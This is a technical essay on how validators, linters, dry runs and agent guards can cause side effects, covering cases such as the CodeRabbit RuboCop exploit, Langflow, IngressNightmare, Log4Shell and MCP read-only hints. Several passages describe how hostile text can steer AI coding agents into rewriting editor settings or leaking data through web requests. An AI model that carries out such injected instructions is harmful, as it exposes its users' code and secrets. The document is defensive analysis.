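Fetching references on a server can also expose an internal network. GitLab's CI Lint tool checks the configuration of a pipeline, the series of automatic steps that builds and tests a project. In December 2021, Shambhuni announced that unauthorised outsiders could use the tool's programming interface to make a GitLab server send requests, a flaw known as server-side request forgery (SSRF). Shambhuni doesn't explain why the linter sends requests, but it is probably because a pipeline's configuration can include other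 files by web address, and the linter needs those files to check the full configuration.

GitLab rated the flaw as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10, and fixed it in versions 14.5.2, 14.4.4 and 14.3.6. Judging by its title, the fix limits who can use the linter. If an organisation restricts registration, external users who aren't developers should no longer have access. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the linter stopped sending requests for people who still have access.

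More than four years later, on 3 February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, "based on evidence of active exploitation". According to NVD's *CVE-2021-39935*, federal agencies had until 24 February to deal with it. CISA gave no details of the attacks, so it isn't clear what attackers reached through the flaw. But some organisations had evidently not updated, perhaps partly because the flaw was rated medium.

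### Settings that contain programs

Besides plain data such as the maximum length of a line, many linters' settings can name a plugin, a program that the linter loads and runs to apply a team's own rules. The settings usually sit in the same repository (the project's shared store of files) as the code. Anyone who proposes a change to the code can therefore also propose a change to the linter, and a checker that uses the project's settings will load the altered linter to inspect the change.

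This happened at CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review proposed code changes. CodeRabbit also ran dozens of conventional tools on each change, including RuboCop, a linter for Ruby. If the repository contained a RuboCop settings file, CodeRabbit passed it to the linter. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, signed up for a free trial in January 2025, created a private repository and proposed a change containing a settings file and an extension for RuboCop. The linter loaded the extension, and Amiet's code ran on one of CodeRabbit's production servers.

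The linter had far more access than it needed because the server gave every program it started a set of credentials. These included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, a database password, and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub. An attacker with the GitHub key could have read and changed customers' code, including code in private repositories, or replaced the programs that customers offered for download with malware. Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at 1 million, the total on CodeRabbit's website, but acknowledges that this probably includes repositories on other platforms, which the GitHub key would not have opened. More than 80,000 accounts and organisations had installed the service on GitHub. Amiet confirmed that the key worked on a couple of installations, then stopped to avoid disrupting the service.

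CodeRabbit's AI reviewer posted a comment warning of a critical security risk in the code Amiet had submitted, while the linter was running that code. A better model wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer had already identified the risk.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes how the company fixed the flaw. Within an hour of receiving Kudelski's report, CodeRabbit had confirmed the flaw and disabled RuboCop. It replaced the exposed keys within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox where its other tools already ran within twelve. An audit found no other service running outside the sandbox, and the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or used the flaw maliciously.

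Neither account mentions a restriction on which extensions RuboCop may load. Amiet thinks that trying to stop such tools from running code "sounds like an impossible task". CodeRabbit supports dozens of them, and any update to one may add a new way to load code. Amiet advises assuming that a linter will run untrusted code, and giving it no secrets and little or no network access.

Marzouk found a related weakness in code editors. A project's settings can tell an editor which program to use to check code in a particular language. Hostile text could lead an agent to change such a setting so that the editor ran a file the attacker chose instead of the real checker. The Hacker News lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed.dev and Claude Code as affected. The attack worked only if the agent could write files without approval, which the report says is the default for files inside the project.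 The agent proposes only an edit to a text file, and the editor runs the attacker's program later as part of a routine check.

Marzouk attributes the problem to makers of AI editors treating the underlying editor's features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years". That seems right, though the assumption was reasonable when only the user could edit the settings, because a setting that chose a program let users do nothing they couldn't already do. When an agent reads hostile text and writes settings, the author of the settings file may no longer be the machine's owner.

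### Executing code to see whether it is valid

RuboCop ran Amiet's code because of a feature for extensions. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents in a visual editor, lets users write their own components in Python. Its validator, which checks this code for errors, ran submitted code as part of its normal procedure.

The validator described in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) parsed the code into a tree and picked out import statements, which load other modules, and function definitions. It tested each import by importing the module, and each function definition by compiling and executing it. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could submit code to the validator without logging in.

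Importing a Python module runs its top-level code. Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, found no way to exploit this step, because an attacker would first have had to place their own file on the server.

Langflow's validator was vulnerable because it executed function definitions. Python doesn't run a function's body until something calls the function, but it evaluates some expressions outside the body as soon as it executes the definition. One example is a default value for an argument. A function that prints an invoice might use today's date if the caller doesn't supply one, and Python works out that default when it defines the function, which may be long before anyone prints an invoice. Another example is a decorator, a marker above a function that typically wraps it in another function, perhaps to require a login first. Python has to evaluate the marker to find out which wrapper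 to apply. Either expression can contain arbitrary code, which Langflow's validator would run.

Python's parser turns text into a tree without running any of it. The submitted code ran only because the validator then executed the definitions. Keysight's *CVE-2025-3248*, a second analysis of the flaw, wrongly says that Python evaluates decorators at "parse time", which makes the problem look unavoidable.

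MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists all Langflow versions before 1.3.0 as affected. Horizon3.ai's notice *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* adds that an attacker could take over the server and reach any data source connected to it. More than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet when Sunkavally published the details in April 2025. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May, less than a month after a third party published a working attack.

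Langflow 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, required a login to use the validator, but the validator still executed whatever a logged-in user submitted. Sunkavally didn't think this added much risk, since Langflow already lets every user run code on the server by design, without a sandbox. MITRE's record is consistent with that view, as it classifies the flaw as missing authentication.

IBM later took a stricter view. In a July 2026 description, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) reproduces, IBM treated the remaining behaviour as a separate critical vulnerability. In versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, any logged-in user could run commands through the validator with the full privileges of the server process. The severity score was 9.9, slightly higher than for the original flaw.

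The login requirement was also weak protection. *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack on the validator that needed no login. Its publisher, Zero Day Initiative, which reports security flaws to software makers, had told Langflow about the flaw in July 2025. It published the advisory in January 2026 with no fix to recommend, and suggested restricting access to the product. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*, lists versions up to 1.4.2 as affected, which includes several released after the login requirement. Attackers were using the flaw by the start of September 2026, according to a warning from the company VulnCheck in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*.

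A month before that, CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) had warned of attacks through another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which also let outsiders run code. According to a social media post on Intruder's page, the flaw combined the validator's behaviour with an automatic login feature that was on by default before version 1.5. Automatic login might also explain why the earlier attack on versions up to 1.4.2 needed no password, though Zero Day Initiative doesn't say so.

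Langflow's developers were still fixing critical flaws in November. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that version 1.13.0 fixed two that could let outsiders bypass authentication or run code. Software of this kind will probably continue to have occasional login flaws. If the validator had only parsed the code it received, an attacker who got past the login could have done no more through this feature than check syntax.

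### What a checker loses by only parsing

Linter maintainers have a good argument for loading a project's code. The bookshop's developers may want a rule against calling an old payment function that charges customers twice. No general-purpose linter includes that rule, so someone has to write it as a plugin. Projects also use frameworks with their own conventions, and a linter that doesn't load the right plugin may report errors in correct code. These false errors are a nuisance to a human author, but an agent that receives them as feedback may "correct" code that was fine.

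The obvious alternative is a parse-only mode, in which the checker reads the text without following references or loading plugins. How much this weakens the check depends on how much those steps contributed to it.

Langflow's validator would probably lose little by not executing the code it checks. It never called the functions, so it couldn't test whether they worked. Executing the definitions could reveal little beyond mistakes, such as a misspelt name, in defaults, decorators and similar expressions. Parsing and compiling the code finds syntax errors without running it. To find missing modules, the validator could compare the names in the import statements with a list of installed packages. That would be slightly less reliable than importing them, since an installed module can still fail to load.

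Stopping JSON schema downloads is more disruptive. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the security fix disabled hints and other help even for the most common settings files. The user agrees that turning downloads off was responsible but calls coding without them "truly horrible". A member of Cursor's team suggests turning downloads back on only in trusted projects, but concedes that this is not a full security control because it doesn't limit which files on the machine the agent can read.

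Both would prefer a list of trusted domains, which Microsoft's VS Code already has and Cursor had not yet adopted. This would stop the editor from contacting an attacker's server directly, but the editor would still send requests during the check and would be only as safe as the sites on the list. Shipping copies of the common schemas with the editor, as W3C urged for XML, would restore most of the help without any requests, but the copies would go out of date between releases and unusual schemas would be missing.

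With GitLab's pipelines, there may be no good local substitute. If half of a configuration is stored elsewhere, a linter that reads only the local half can't check whether the whole pipeline will work. For linters like RuboCop, there is a partial substitute. An operator can ignore the project's settings and supply its own, with a fixed set of plugins it has reviewed. This keeps the general rules and those for popular frameworks but loses the bookshop's rule about payments. The operator also has to review the plugins again whenever they change, for every tool the service supports.

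A parse-only checker should at least report which references and plugins it skipped, because "no errors found" otherwise suggests a fuller check than it made. The developer can run the full linter once someone has agreed to run the project's code. Building the project or running its tests executes that code anyway, so the linter's plugins add much less risk then than while a reviewer is still deciding whether to trust the change.

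## Template expansion and configuration tests

Langflow's validator ran text that somebody had submitted as code. A guard can also end up running plain data, such as a name or an email address, if it inserts the data into a larger text and passes that text to a program that follows instructions in it. Programmers call the insertion template expansion, because the software fills gaps in a prepared text, the template.

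Suppose a florist's AI agent takes orders by email and writes them up for an ordering program. The program reads a text file with one instruction per line. A "Flowers" line lists what to pack, a "Card" line gives the card's message, and a "Copy to" line makes the program email the order to someone. The florist's template has only the Flowers and Card lines, each with a gap to fill.

A customer orders tulips with a card message that reads "Happy birthday", followed by a line break and "Copy to: all customers". The software pastes the whole message into the blank after "Card". A line break ends an instruction in the ordering program's format, so the program reads the customer's single message as two instructions.

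Suppose the florist approves each order personally, but a guard first has the ordering program read the order and report any errors. If the program sends copies as it reads, this check emails every customer. The florist may then spot the odd message and reject the order, but the emails have already been sent.

The finished text doesn't show which words came from the florist's developer and which from the customer, just as the requests from Hardy's compiler didn't show whose authority it was using. But expanding templates before checking them lets guards catch errors that appear only in the finished text.

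### How ingress-nginx checked a proposed change

Kubernetes manages programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Users submit structured descriptions of what they want, called objects, to a central service called the API server. An Ingress object describes how web traffic from outside should reach an application. A cluster needs an add-on called an ingress controller to act on Ingress objects. The Kubernetes project's own controller, ingress-nginx, translated them into configuration for the web server nginx. More than 40% of clusters used it in March 2025, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025).

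To catch mistakes early, ingress-nginx included an admission webhook, a service that Kubernetes calls to accept, alter or reject a change before storing it. Datadog's *The 'IngressNightmare' vulnerabilities in the Kubernetes Ingress NGINX Controller* (2025) explains the order of events:

1. A user asks the API server to create or change an Ingress object.
2. The API server sends the proposed object to the webhook.
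3. The webhook fills values from the object into a template, which produces an nginx configuration, and saves it as a temporary file.
4. The webhook runs nginx in a mode that tests the file without putting it into service.
5. If the test succeeds, the API server stores the object.
6. The controller notices the stored object and updates the configuration of the running server.

The check was thorough because the webhook used nginx itself to test whether it would accept a configuration. The webhook and the controller were in the same codebase and could share code, so the test should have closely matched actual operation.

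The security company Wiz found the flaw and describes it in *IngressNightmare*. At the third step, an attacker could use several values from the object to insert extra configuration instructions into the file. This didn't immediately let the attacker run code, because many instructions have no useful effect in a test. But Wiz found one that made nginx load code from a file as soon as it read the instruction, even during a test. The nginx documentation didn't mention this behaviour.

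Kubernetes disclosed the flaw on 24 March 2025 as CVE-2025-1974, along with four related ones. It rated the severity at 9.8 out of 10.

### Who could reach the check, and what it could reach

Creating an Ingress object requires a fairly high level of permission, so the API server would have rejected most attackers' requests at the first step. But the webhook didn't require its callers to log in. Only the API server was supposed to call it, but by default any program on the cluster's internal network could. An attacker could therefore skip the first step and send an object directly to the webhook.

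Wiz estimated that about 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable. It also found over 6,500 clusters, some belonging to Fortune 500 companies, that exposed the webhook to the public internet. In the other vulnerable environments, an attacker would first have needed access to the internal network. Wiz didn't consider this much of an obstacle, since one compromised application in the cluster would be enough. It also said the flaw combined well with server-side request forgery. Kubernetes warned that in many common set-ups, anyone connected to the corporate network could reach the cluster's internal network.

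The webhook and the controller ran together, so code that ran during the test had the controller's permissions. By default, the controller could read every Secret in the cluster. Kubernetes keeps passwords, keys and certificates in Secrets, so an attacker who could read them all could often take over the whole cluster. The controller needs some certificates to serve encrypted sites, but checking whether a configuration is valid shouldn't require access to every password in the cluster. Wiz was surprised that nobody had limited these permissions.

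OSV's *CVE-2025-1974* (2025) classifies the flaw as CWE-653, which an alert from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, calls "Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization". The alert classifies the four related flaws as input validation errors. This division seems right. The input errors let an attacker add instructions to a file, but they became critical because the webhook tested that file in an environment with access to the cluster's secrets, and did so for anyone who sent a request.

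Rejecting the object wouldn't have stopped the attack. Datadog lists the error that nginx logs after a successful attack, which suggests that the test failed and the webhook would have rejected the object, but only after the attacker's code had run. Datadog also suggests looking for attacks by comparing the webhook's log with the API server's log. Each check in the webhook's log should match a change in the API server's log, and a check without a match may mean that somebody called the webhook directly.

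Kubernetes webhook developers are asked to declare any side effects, mainly for dry runs, but they can declare only the effects they know about.

### Filtering the values, then dropping the test

The maintainers had tried for years to keep dangerous instructions out of the template. Version 1.2.0 added an inspector that searched every field of an Ingress object for such instructions, in the webhook and again in the controller (Kubernetes, 2022). Datadog notes that researchers still found a similar injection flaw in 2023. Version 1.12.0 began checking one group of fields against strict patterns by default. This closed one of the holes that Wiz later reported, but another was in a field outside that group.

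Wiz's timeline shows that the values were hard to filter. The maintainers proposed a fix for one of the injection flaws on 9 January 2025, and Wiz reported a way around it the next day. The maintainers proposed a fix for CVE-2025-1974 on 12 January, and Wiz bypassed it within four days. On 20 February, the maintainers told Wiz that they had removed the configuration test from the webhook.

Versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1 contain the fixes. The release notes for 1.12.1, as reproduced in GCVE's *Ingress NGINX Controller for Kubernetes* (2025), describe the removal of the old check as unfortunate but necessary. The controller still tests each configuration before loading it, so a mistake doesn't bring nginx down. But Kubernetes may now store an invalid object, which may leave the controller unable to update its configuration until someone finds the error in its logs. Where several teams share a controller,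 one team's mistake could delay everyone's changes. The old check would have caught many such mistakes when their author submitted them.

The remaining test can presumably still load code if a harmful instruction gets into the file. But it adds little risk, because it now runs only on objects that the API server has accepted from a user with permission to create them, and nginx is about to load the configuration anyway.

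Administrators who couldn't upgrade immediately were safer with the webhook off, and Kubernetes and Wiz both recommended turning it off temporarily. They also reminded administrators to turn it back on after upgrading, because it still caught other mistakes.

In November 2025, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) announced that maintenance of the controller would end in March 2026. For years, only one or two people had developed it, in their spare time. The announcement cites "snippets", a feature that let users add their own nginx instructions, as an option that people once found helpful but later came to see as a serious security flaw. In January 2026, two Kubernetes committees issued a joint statement, *Ingress NGINX* (2026), that blamed "fundamental design decisions that exacerbate security flaws" and concluded that adding staff couldn't save the project.

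Strong (2026) announced the last versions of the ingress-nginx controller on 13 March in *Ingress-nginx final releases*, with a patch for one more flaw. Existing installations still work but will get no more security fixes. In January, about half of cloud native environments relied on the controller. In July, CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, pointed out that organisations can keep their Ingress objects if they switch to another controller, because Kubernetes still supports the format.

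### Log4Shell and the record of a refusal

A guard that refuses a request usually logs what it refused. That log entry counts as part of the verdict only if writing it has no other effect. The Log4Shell vulnerability, disclosed in December 2021, let attackers run code on other people's machines by getting the Java library Log4j to log a crafted string.

Log4j is a logging library that volunteers maintain under the Apache Software Foundation. Developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. The library could expand "lookups", replacing these special notations with values such as the version of Java in use. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, traces the flaw behind that event to July 2013, when the project accepted a new kind of lookup from a community member. This lookup used a standard Java feature to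 retrieve data from a directory server, which could be anywhere on the internet and could supply program code.

Log4j expanded lookups both in its own settings, which administrators write, and in the messages that programs logged. Those messages often contain text from strangers, such as the user name in a failed login, so anyone who could get the right text into a log could make the machine contact a server of their choice and run code from it. Apache Logging Services' *Security* page rates the flaw, known as Log4Shell, at the maximum severity of 10.0.

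Refusing the request didn't prevent this if the program logged the refused text. Cloudflare's *Inside the Log4j2 vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021) describes a hypothetical billing system that logs an error when it can't find a customer's first name. A malicious customer enters the text as a first name in an order. The web server and the customer database may pass it along without harm, and the billing system may log it hours or days later. A machine that isn't exposed to the internet could therefore be vulnerable, whether or not the web server used Java.

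Apache released a fix, version 2.15.0, on 10 December, a day after the flaw became public. The fix was incomplete for some unusual configurations, and within days Apache released version 2.16.0, which removed lookups in messages altogether. Apache described the removal as extra hardening that the original flaw didn't strictly require. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for its customers, blocked requests that contained the notation in common places, but had to keep updating its rules as attackers varied the text.

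Even organisations that escaped attack had to do a lot of work in response. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

Careful programming didn't necessarily help. Log4j lets a developer write the fixed wording of a message with gaps and pass the values separately, which is normally good protection against template problems. But as *You might need more than -Dlog4j2.formatMsgNoLookups* points out, the library looked for lookups after it had filled the gaps, so it interpreted the values as well as the wording. Apache's *Log4j threat model* now says that the library evaluates only the fixed wording when it fills in values.

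Even a logging library that works correctly can't control how other programs use its logs. Apache Logging Services warns about "active sinks", programs that treat log text as instructions in another language, such as a spreadsheet that calculates any formula it finds in a field. The maintainers don't try to defend against these, since they can't anticipate every program that might read a log. An AI agent that reviews logs of refused tool calls is arguably an active sink too, because hostile text in those calls could steer it.

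### An email address in Claude Code's startup command

When a user opens a folder in a coding tool such as Claude Code, they see a prompt to say whether they trust the folder's contents. By the time this prompt appeared, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.105 had run a command that included text from the folder.

Git, a program that developers use to track changes to code, stores the user's email address in its settings, and a project folder can have its own Git settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-j4h9-wv2m-wrf7* (2025), Claude Code read the address at startup and inserted it into a shell command. Some characters have a special meaning in a shell command, so someone who controlled the folder's Git settings could put commands where the address should be. Those commands would run before the user had answered the trust prompt.

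OSV rates the severity at 8.5 out of 10, while NVD's *CVE-2025-59041 Detail* (2025) lists a score of 8.7. CISA noted in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59041* record that a demonstration of the attack existed. None of the three mentions a real attack. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported the flaw to Anthropic. The fixed version avoids running commands built from untrusted settings, validates inputs and neutralises special characters in them. Users with automatic updates received this version automatically.

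The OSV and NVD entries don't include the command's purpose, and the command may not have been a check. It ran before the required approval, as did code in several other tools for different reasons. The user hadn't yet said whether they trusted the folder, so Claude Code had no basis for trusting a Git address that came from it. The mistake is understandable because a developer's Git address is normally their own, so it doesn't look like hostile input.

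### Keeping values apart from instructions

The usual remedy is to pass values as separate arguments or as structured data, so that the receiving program never has to work out where a value ends. Most programming languages can start another program directly, without a shell, and give it a list of arguments, so an email address full of strange characters remains one argument. The florist's software could likewise send each order as a set of labelled fields, and a line break in the card message would stay part of the message. A guard for an agent often has this advantage from the start, because a tool call arrives as structured data, but loses it if it pastes the arguments into a command to inspect them.

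This works only if the receiving program also keeps the values separate, which Log4j didn't. Ingress-nginx couldn't keep them separate because nginx reads its configuration as text. In such cases, developers have to restrict the values instead. Accepting only values that match a narrow pattern, such as a host name made of letters, digits, dots and hyphens, is generally safer than searching for dangerous ones. Like parsing, such a check has no side effects. The ingress-nginx release notes recommend it for the fields it covers, now that the webhook no longer tests the whole configuration. But every field that goes into the template needs a pattern, even if it seems an unlikely target.

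Pattern checks also can't show whether the finished configuration works, so a developer may still want to test it. Wiz concludes that nginx's test mode "should be considered harmful" and wants the nginx documentation to make the danger clearer. This conclusion is too strong for administrators who test their own files, since they are about to load those files anyway, but it seems fair for a guard. In test mode, a program normally doesn't put the configuration into service, but it may still act on some instructions while reading it.

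A guard should therefore test a configuration only where it would be acceptable to run it. One such place is the real server after approval, where ingress-nginx now tests configurations. Another is a disposable environment with no secrets or network access, similar to the sandbox CodeRabbit uses for its linters. Testing there would restore the early warning that ingress-nginx users lost, but somebody would have to maintain the environment. It would also lack the real certificates, so some valid configurations might fail unless the operator supplied dummy certificates.

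## Dry runs, plans and query previews

Nginx's test mode is a dry run, a mode that should report what an action would do without doing it. Many tools that agents use offer one. Dry runs are useful to a guard because the text of a command often doesn't show how large its effects will be.

Suppose a cinema's AI agent proposes to delete every unpaid booking more than a day old from the bookings database. The command is the same whether it would remove 12 bookings or 12,000, so the manager who has to approve it wants to know how many it would delete. The guard can find out in three ways. It can predict the number from a model of the database, such as stored statistics about its tables. It can run the command through the usual steps and stop just before the database stores the change. Or it can delete the bookings, count them and restore them.

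| Design | What the guard learns | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result from a model | An estimate, which may be wrong | Nothing from the action itself, though collecting facts for the model may take requests |
| Follow the real path but stop before the write | Whether each step would accept the action | Anything that those steps do besides the final write |
| Run everything, then undo it | What the action really did | Anything that the undo can't reach, such as an email |

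Accuracy generally improves down the table, and the risk of side effects grows with it.

### Kubernetes' dry run

Kubernetes, a cluster manager, offers two kinds of dry run. The client version only prints the object that the user's machine would have sent. The server version sends the object to the API server, marked as a dry run. Under the design in *KEP-576* (2018), the server then processes the request as normal but doesn't store the result. It fills in default values, merges the change with any existing object and runs the usual checks. A user who tries to create something that already exists gets the same error as in a real attempt. The preview leaves a few fields blank, such as the object's unique ID, because a later real request would produce different values.

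Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the API server guarantees it won't store an object submitted in a dry run. But the dry run still goes through the usual checks, including admission webhooks, which are separate services that may belong to other teams or companies. The guarantee doesn't cover what those services do when the API server calls them.

According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, most webhooks work only on the content they receive, but some make "out-of-band changes", which Kubernetes calls side effects. Some of Kubernetes' built-in checks also have side effects. The quota check, for example, uses the values in a request to adjust how much quota remains.

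A webhook's side effects can cause trouble even without a dry run. After a webhook has accepted an object, another webhook may alter or reject it, or the server may lose power before storing it. A webhook that adds each new application to an inventory would then list one that doesn't exist. Kubernetes therefore requires any webhook with side effects to have a process that regularly checks its records against the cluster and corrects them.

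For dry runs, Kubernetes has a stricter rule, probably the most complete one in wide use for side effects in guards. Whoever registers a webhook has to fill in a field called sideEffects with one of two values:

- None means that calling the webhook never has side effects.
- NoneOnDryRun means that calling it may have side effects, but the webhook suppresses them when the request carries the dry-run mark.

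If a webhook declares neither, the API server doesn't call it, and the user's dry run fails. An older version of the format also accepted "Some" and "Unknown", and treated a blank field as "Unknown". The server refuses dry runs that match a webhook with either value. Skipping the webhook and continuing would have been more convenient, but the user's preview would have left out one of the checks.

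The rule depends on people filling in the field accurately, since the API server doesn't verify it. Kopf's *Admission control*, part of the documentation for a framework used to extend Kubernetes, gives "no side effects" as the default. A developer who has never heard of the field therefore declares "no side effects" by leaving the setting alone.

Kubernetes' definition also focuses on changes. A webhook might send each program's name to an outside scanning service to check whether the program is safe. The webhook changes nothing, so its developer could honestly declare "None", but a dry run would still reveal the program's name to the service before anyone had decided to use the program.

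Knative, a platform for running applications on Kubernetes, documents its behaviour in more detail than the field allows. During a server dry run, its webhooks fill in defaults and validate the object, but Knative contacts no external systems. This makes the check weaker, because Knative doesn't look up the application's image, the package that contains its code. A misspelt image name may well pass the dry run and fail later.

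Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* currently recommends avoiding side effects where possible and using built-in policies, which don't need a webhook server, for simpler checks.

### Terraform's plan

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, sets up servers, networks and other infrastructure from text files. Its plan step compares the files with the existing infrastructure and lists the changes Terraform would make, and its apply step makes them. Someone can read the list before the changes are made, which makes the plan an attractive guard for an agent that edits the files. Terraform's design document *planning behaviors* says that any action with externally visible side effects should go through both steps, but acknowledges "historical exceptions".

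Terraform often needs information that isn't in its configuration files to produce a plan, such as the identifier of an existing network. The files can name data sources that supply it. HashiCorp's *Data Sources* explains that Terraform reads these during planning when it can, and that the plan shows when a read has to wait until the apply step. HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* describes data sources as fetching data without creating or modifying resources, but reading them during planning still means sending requests before anyone can see the plan.

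One kind of Terraform data source gets its data by running a program named in the configuration files. According to the documentation for version 0.9, Terraform passes this program all the environment variables it can see, and runs the program again each time it refreshes its information. Environment variables often hold the passwords and keys for a company's cloud account. The documentation also says that a data source is expected to have "no observable side-effects", and HashiCorp gives plugin authors much the same guidance. As with Kubernetes, this guidance doesn't restrict what the programs can do.

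An agent's edit can therefore take effect during the plan. If the edit adds a data source that runs a program, a guard that produces a plan for the user to review will run the program before the user sees the plan, much as CodeRabbit's linter ran Amiet's extension. To reduce this risk, a guard can parse the files first and, if they contain such a data source, ask the user before planning.

### Deleting rows and putting them back

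The PostgreSQL database has a command, EXPLAIN, that shows how it would carry out a statement. Used on its own, EXPLAIN lists the steps and estimates how many rows each would involve, without running the statement. The cinema manager might see an estimate of 40 unpaid bookings, which could be far off if the database's statistics are old.

With the ANALYZE option, EXPLAIN runs the statement to get true row counts and times. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that the command discards any rows a query would have returned, but other side effects "will happen as usual". A guard that used this option to check the agent's proposal would therefore delete the bookings. The bookings would also be deleted if a guard let the agent run any command beginning with EXPLAIN, on the assumption that explaining a statement doesn't change anything, and the agent used ANALYZE.

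For statements that change data, PostgreSQL's documentation recommends running `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together, and then rolling it back to discard the changes. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, a 2020 mailing-list discussion, developers considered an option that would do this automatically. One of them, Tom Lane, thought the option wasn't a bad idea but strongly opposed turning it on by default because the existing behaviour was so long established.

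Suppose the cinema's guard follows the advice, and 300 bookings match. The database has a trigger, a routine that runs automatically whenever someone deletes a booking. The trigger adds a row to a table of cancellations, gives that row the next cancellation number, and calls an outside service that emails the customer.

| What happens during the trial | After the rollback |
|---|---|
| The database deletes 300 bookings | The bookings are back |
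| The trigger adds 300 rows to the cancellations table | The rows are gone |
| The trigger uses 300 cancellation numbers | The next real cancellation skips those numbers |
| The email service writes to 300 customers | The customers still have the emails |

The manager gets the right number, decides 300 is suspiciously high, and refuses. The bookings table is unchanged, but 300 people believe they have lost their seats.

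The missing numbers matter much less, and are usually harmless unless an auditor expects an unbroken series. PostgreSQL doesn't take back numbers from a sequence, its usual kind of counter, because other users may have taken later ones. The trial also locks the bookings while it runs, so a customer who tries to pay then may have to wait.

The guard could have run an ordinary query to count the bookings matching the same condition, which would have given the manager the same number without setting off the trigger. The guard still has to write the query itself, or at least inspect it closely, because a query can call functions that change data. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) therefore warn in *Can You Undo It?* that SELECT at the start of a database call isn't enough evidence that the call only reads.

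### Tools marked as read-only

Agents often reach databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Since March 2025, the server that provides a tool has been able to attach hints about how the tool behaves. The readOnlyHint indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. Other hints cover whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. An agent's software might, for example, skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A guard could likewise use the hint to decide which tools it may call during a check.

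If the server gives no hints, the software should assume that the tool may change or destroy things and may contact outsiders. When the server does give hints, the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the software to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The same server supplies the tool and describes it, so a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

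When reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use the hints were. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that software should ignore hints from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call everything a hint and let each developer decide how much weight to give it. According to the blog post, most software in practice trusts a server because the user installed it. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

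A correct read-only hint can still mislead a guard. A tool that fetches a web page may change nothing, so its developer can mark it as read-only, but it still sends the address to the site. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs from two collections of agent tests and worked out where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. A rule that required approval only for writes would have paused the agent before 18 of those actions. A second rule also required approval for calls that could send data out after the agent had read something, unless the destination was on an approved list. It would have paused the agent before all 29.

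All 11 additional cases depended on treating a web visit as a way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the first. That is a very good tradeoff if it holds elsewhere, but the runs all used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show whether a person would have refused.

Waghmare and Sufi also compared the hints with their own registry, which rates how easily someone could undo each of 536 tools' effects. The hints and the registry disagreed on 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. For 20 tools, the hints would have let a call through where the registry required approval, and for 41, the hints would have required approval where the registry let the call through. The registry's ratings are drafts that its developers produced with AI help, so these disagreements don't show how often the hints are wrong. When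 Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry. In that review, the AI suggested rating one browser search tool as read-only because it had missed an option for naming an output file.

A fixed hint can't describe a tool whose effect depends on its arguments, such as a database tool that can both read and delete. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed letting the agent's software send the server the arguments it intends to use before making a call, and receive a more specific description of the tool. This would give the guard better information, but the server would get the arguments before anyone had approved the call. The specification already advises developers to show users a tool's inputs before contacting the server, so that private data doesn't leak. Software that makes these advance queries would need to follow the same advice.

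### Simulating an agent's actions

One more general way to preview what an agent will do is to replace the real environment with a simulated one. *ToolEmu*, a 2024 system summarised in *POLAR* (2026), imitates the results of tool calls so that developers can test an agent before they deploy it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) suggests putting a model between the agent and the world during use as well, so that the agent could find out roughly what a command would return without running it.

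*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes a set-up in which an agent can try out actions in a learned simulator before committing to one. For example, an agent locked in a room can simulate breaking down a metal door and crawling through an air vent before choosing between them. The simulator runs separately, so simulated attempts leave the actual door intact. As the title states, current agents fail to use this tool for foresight.

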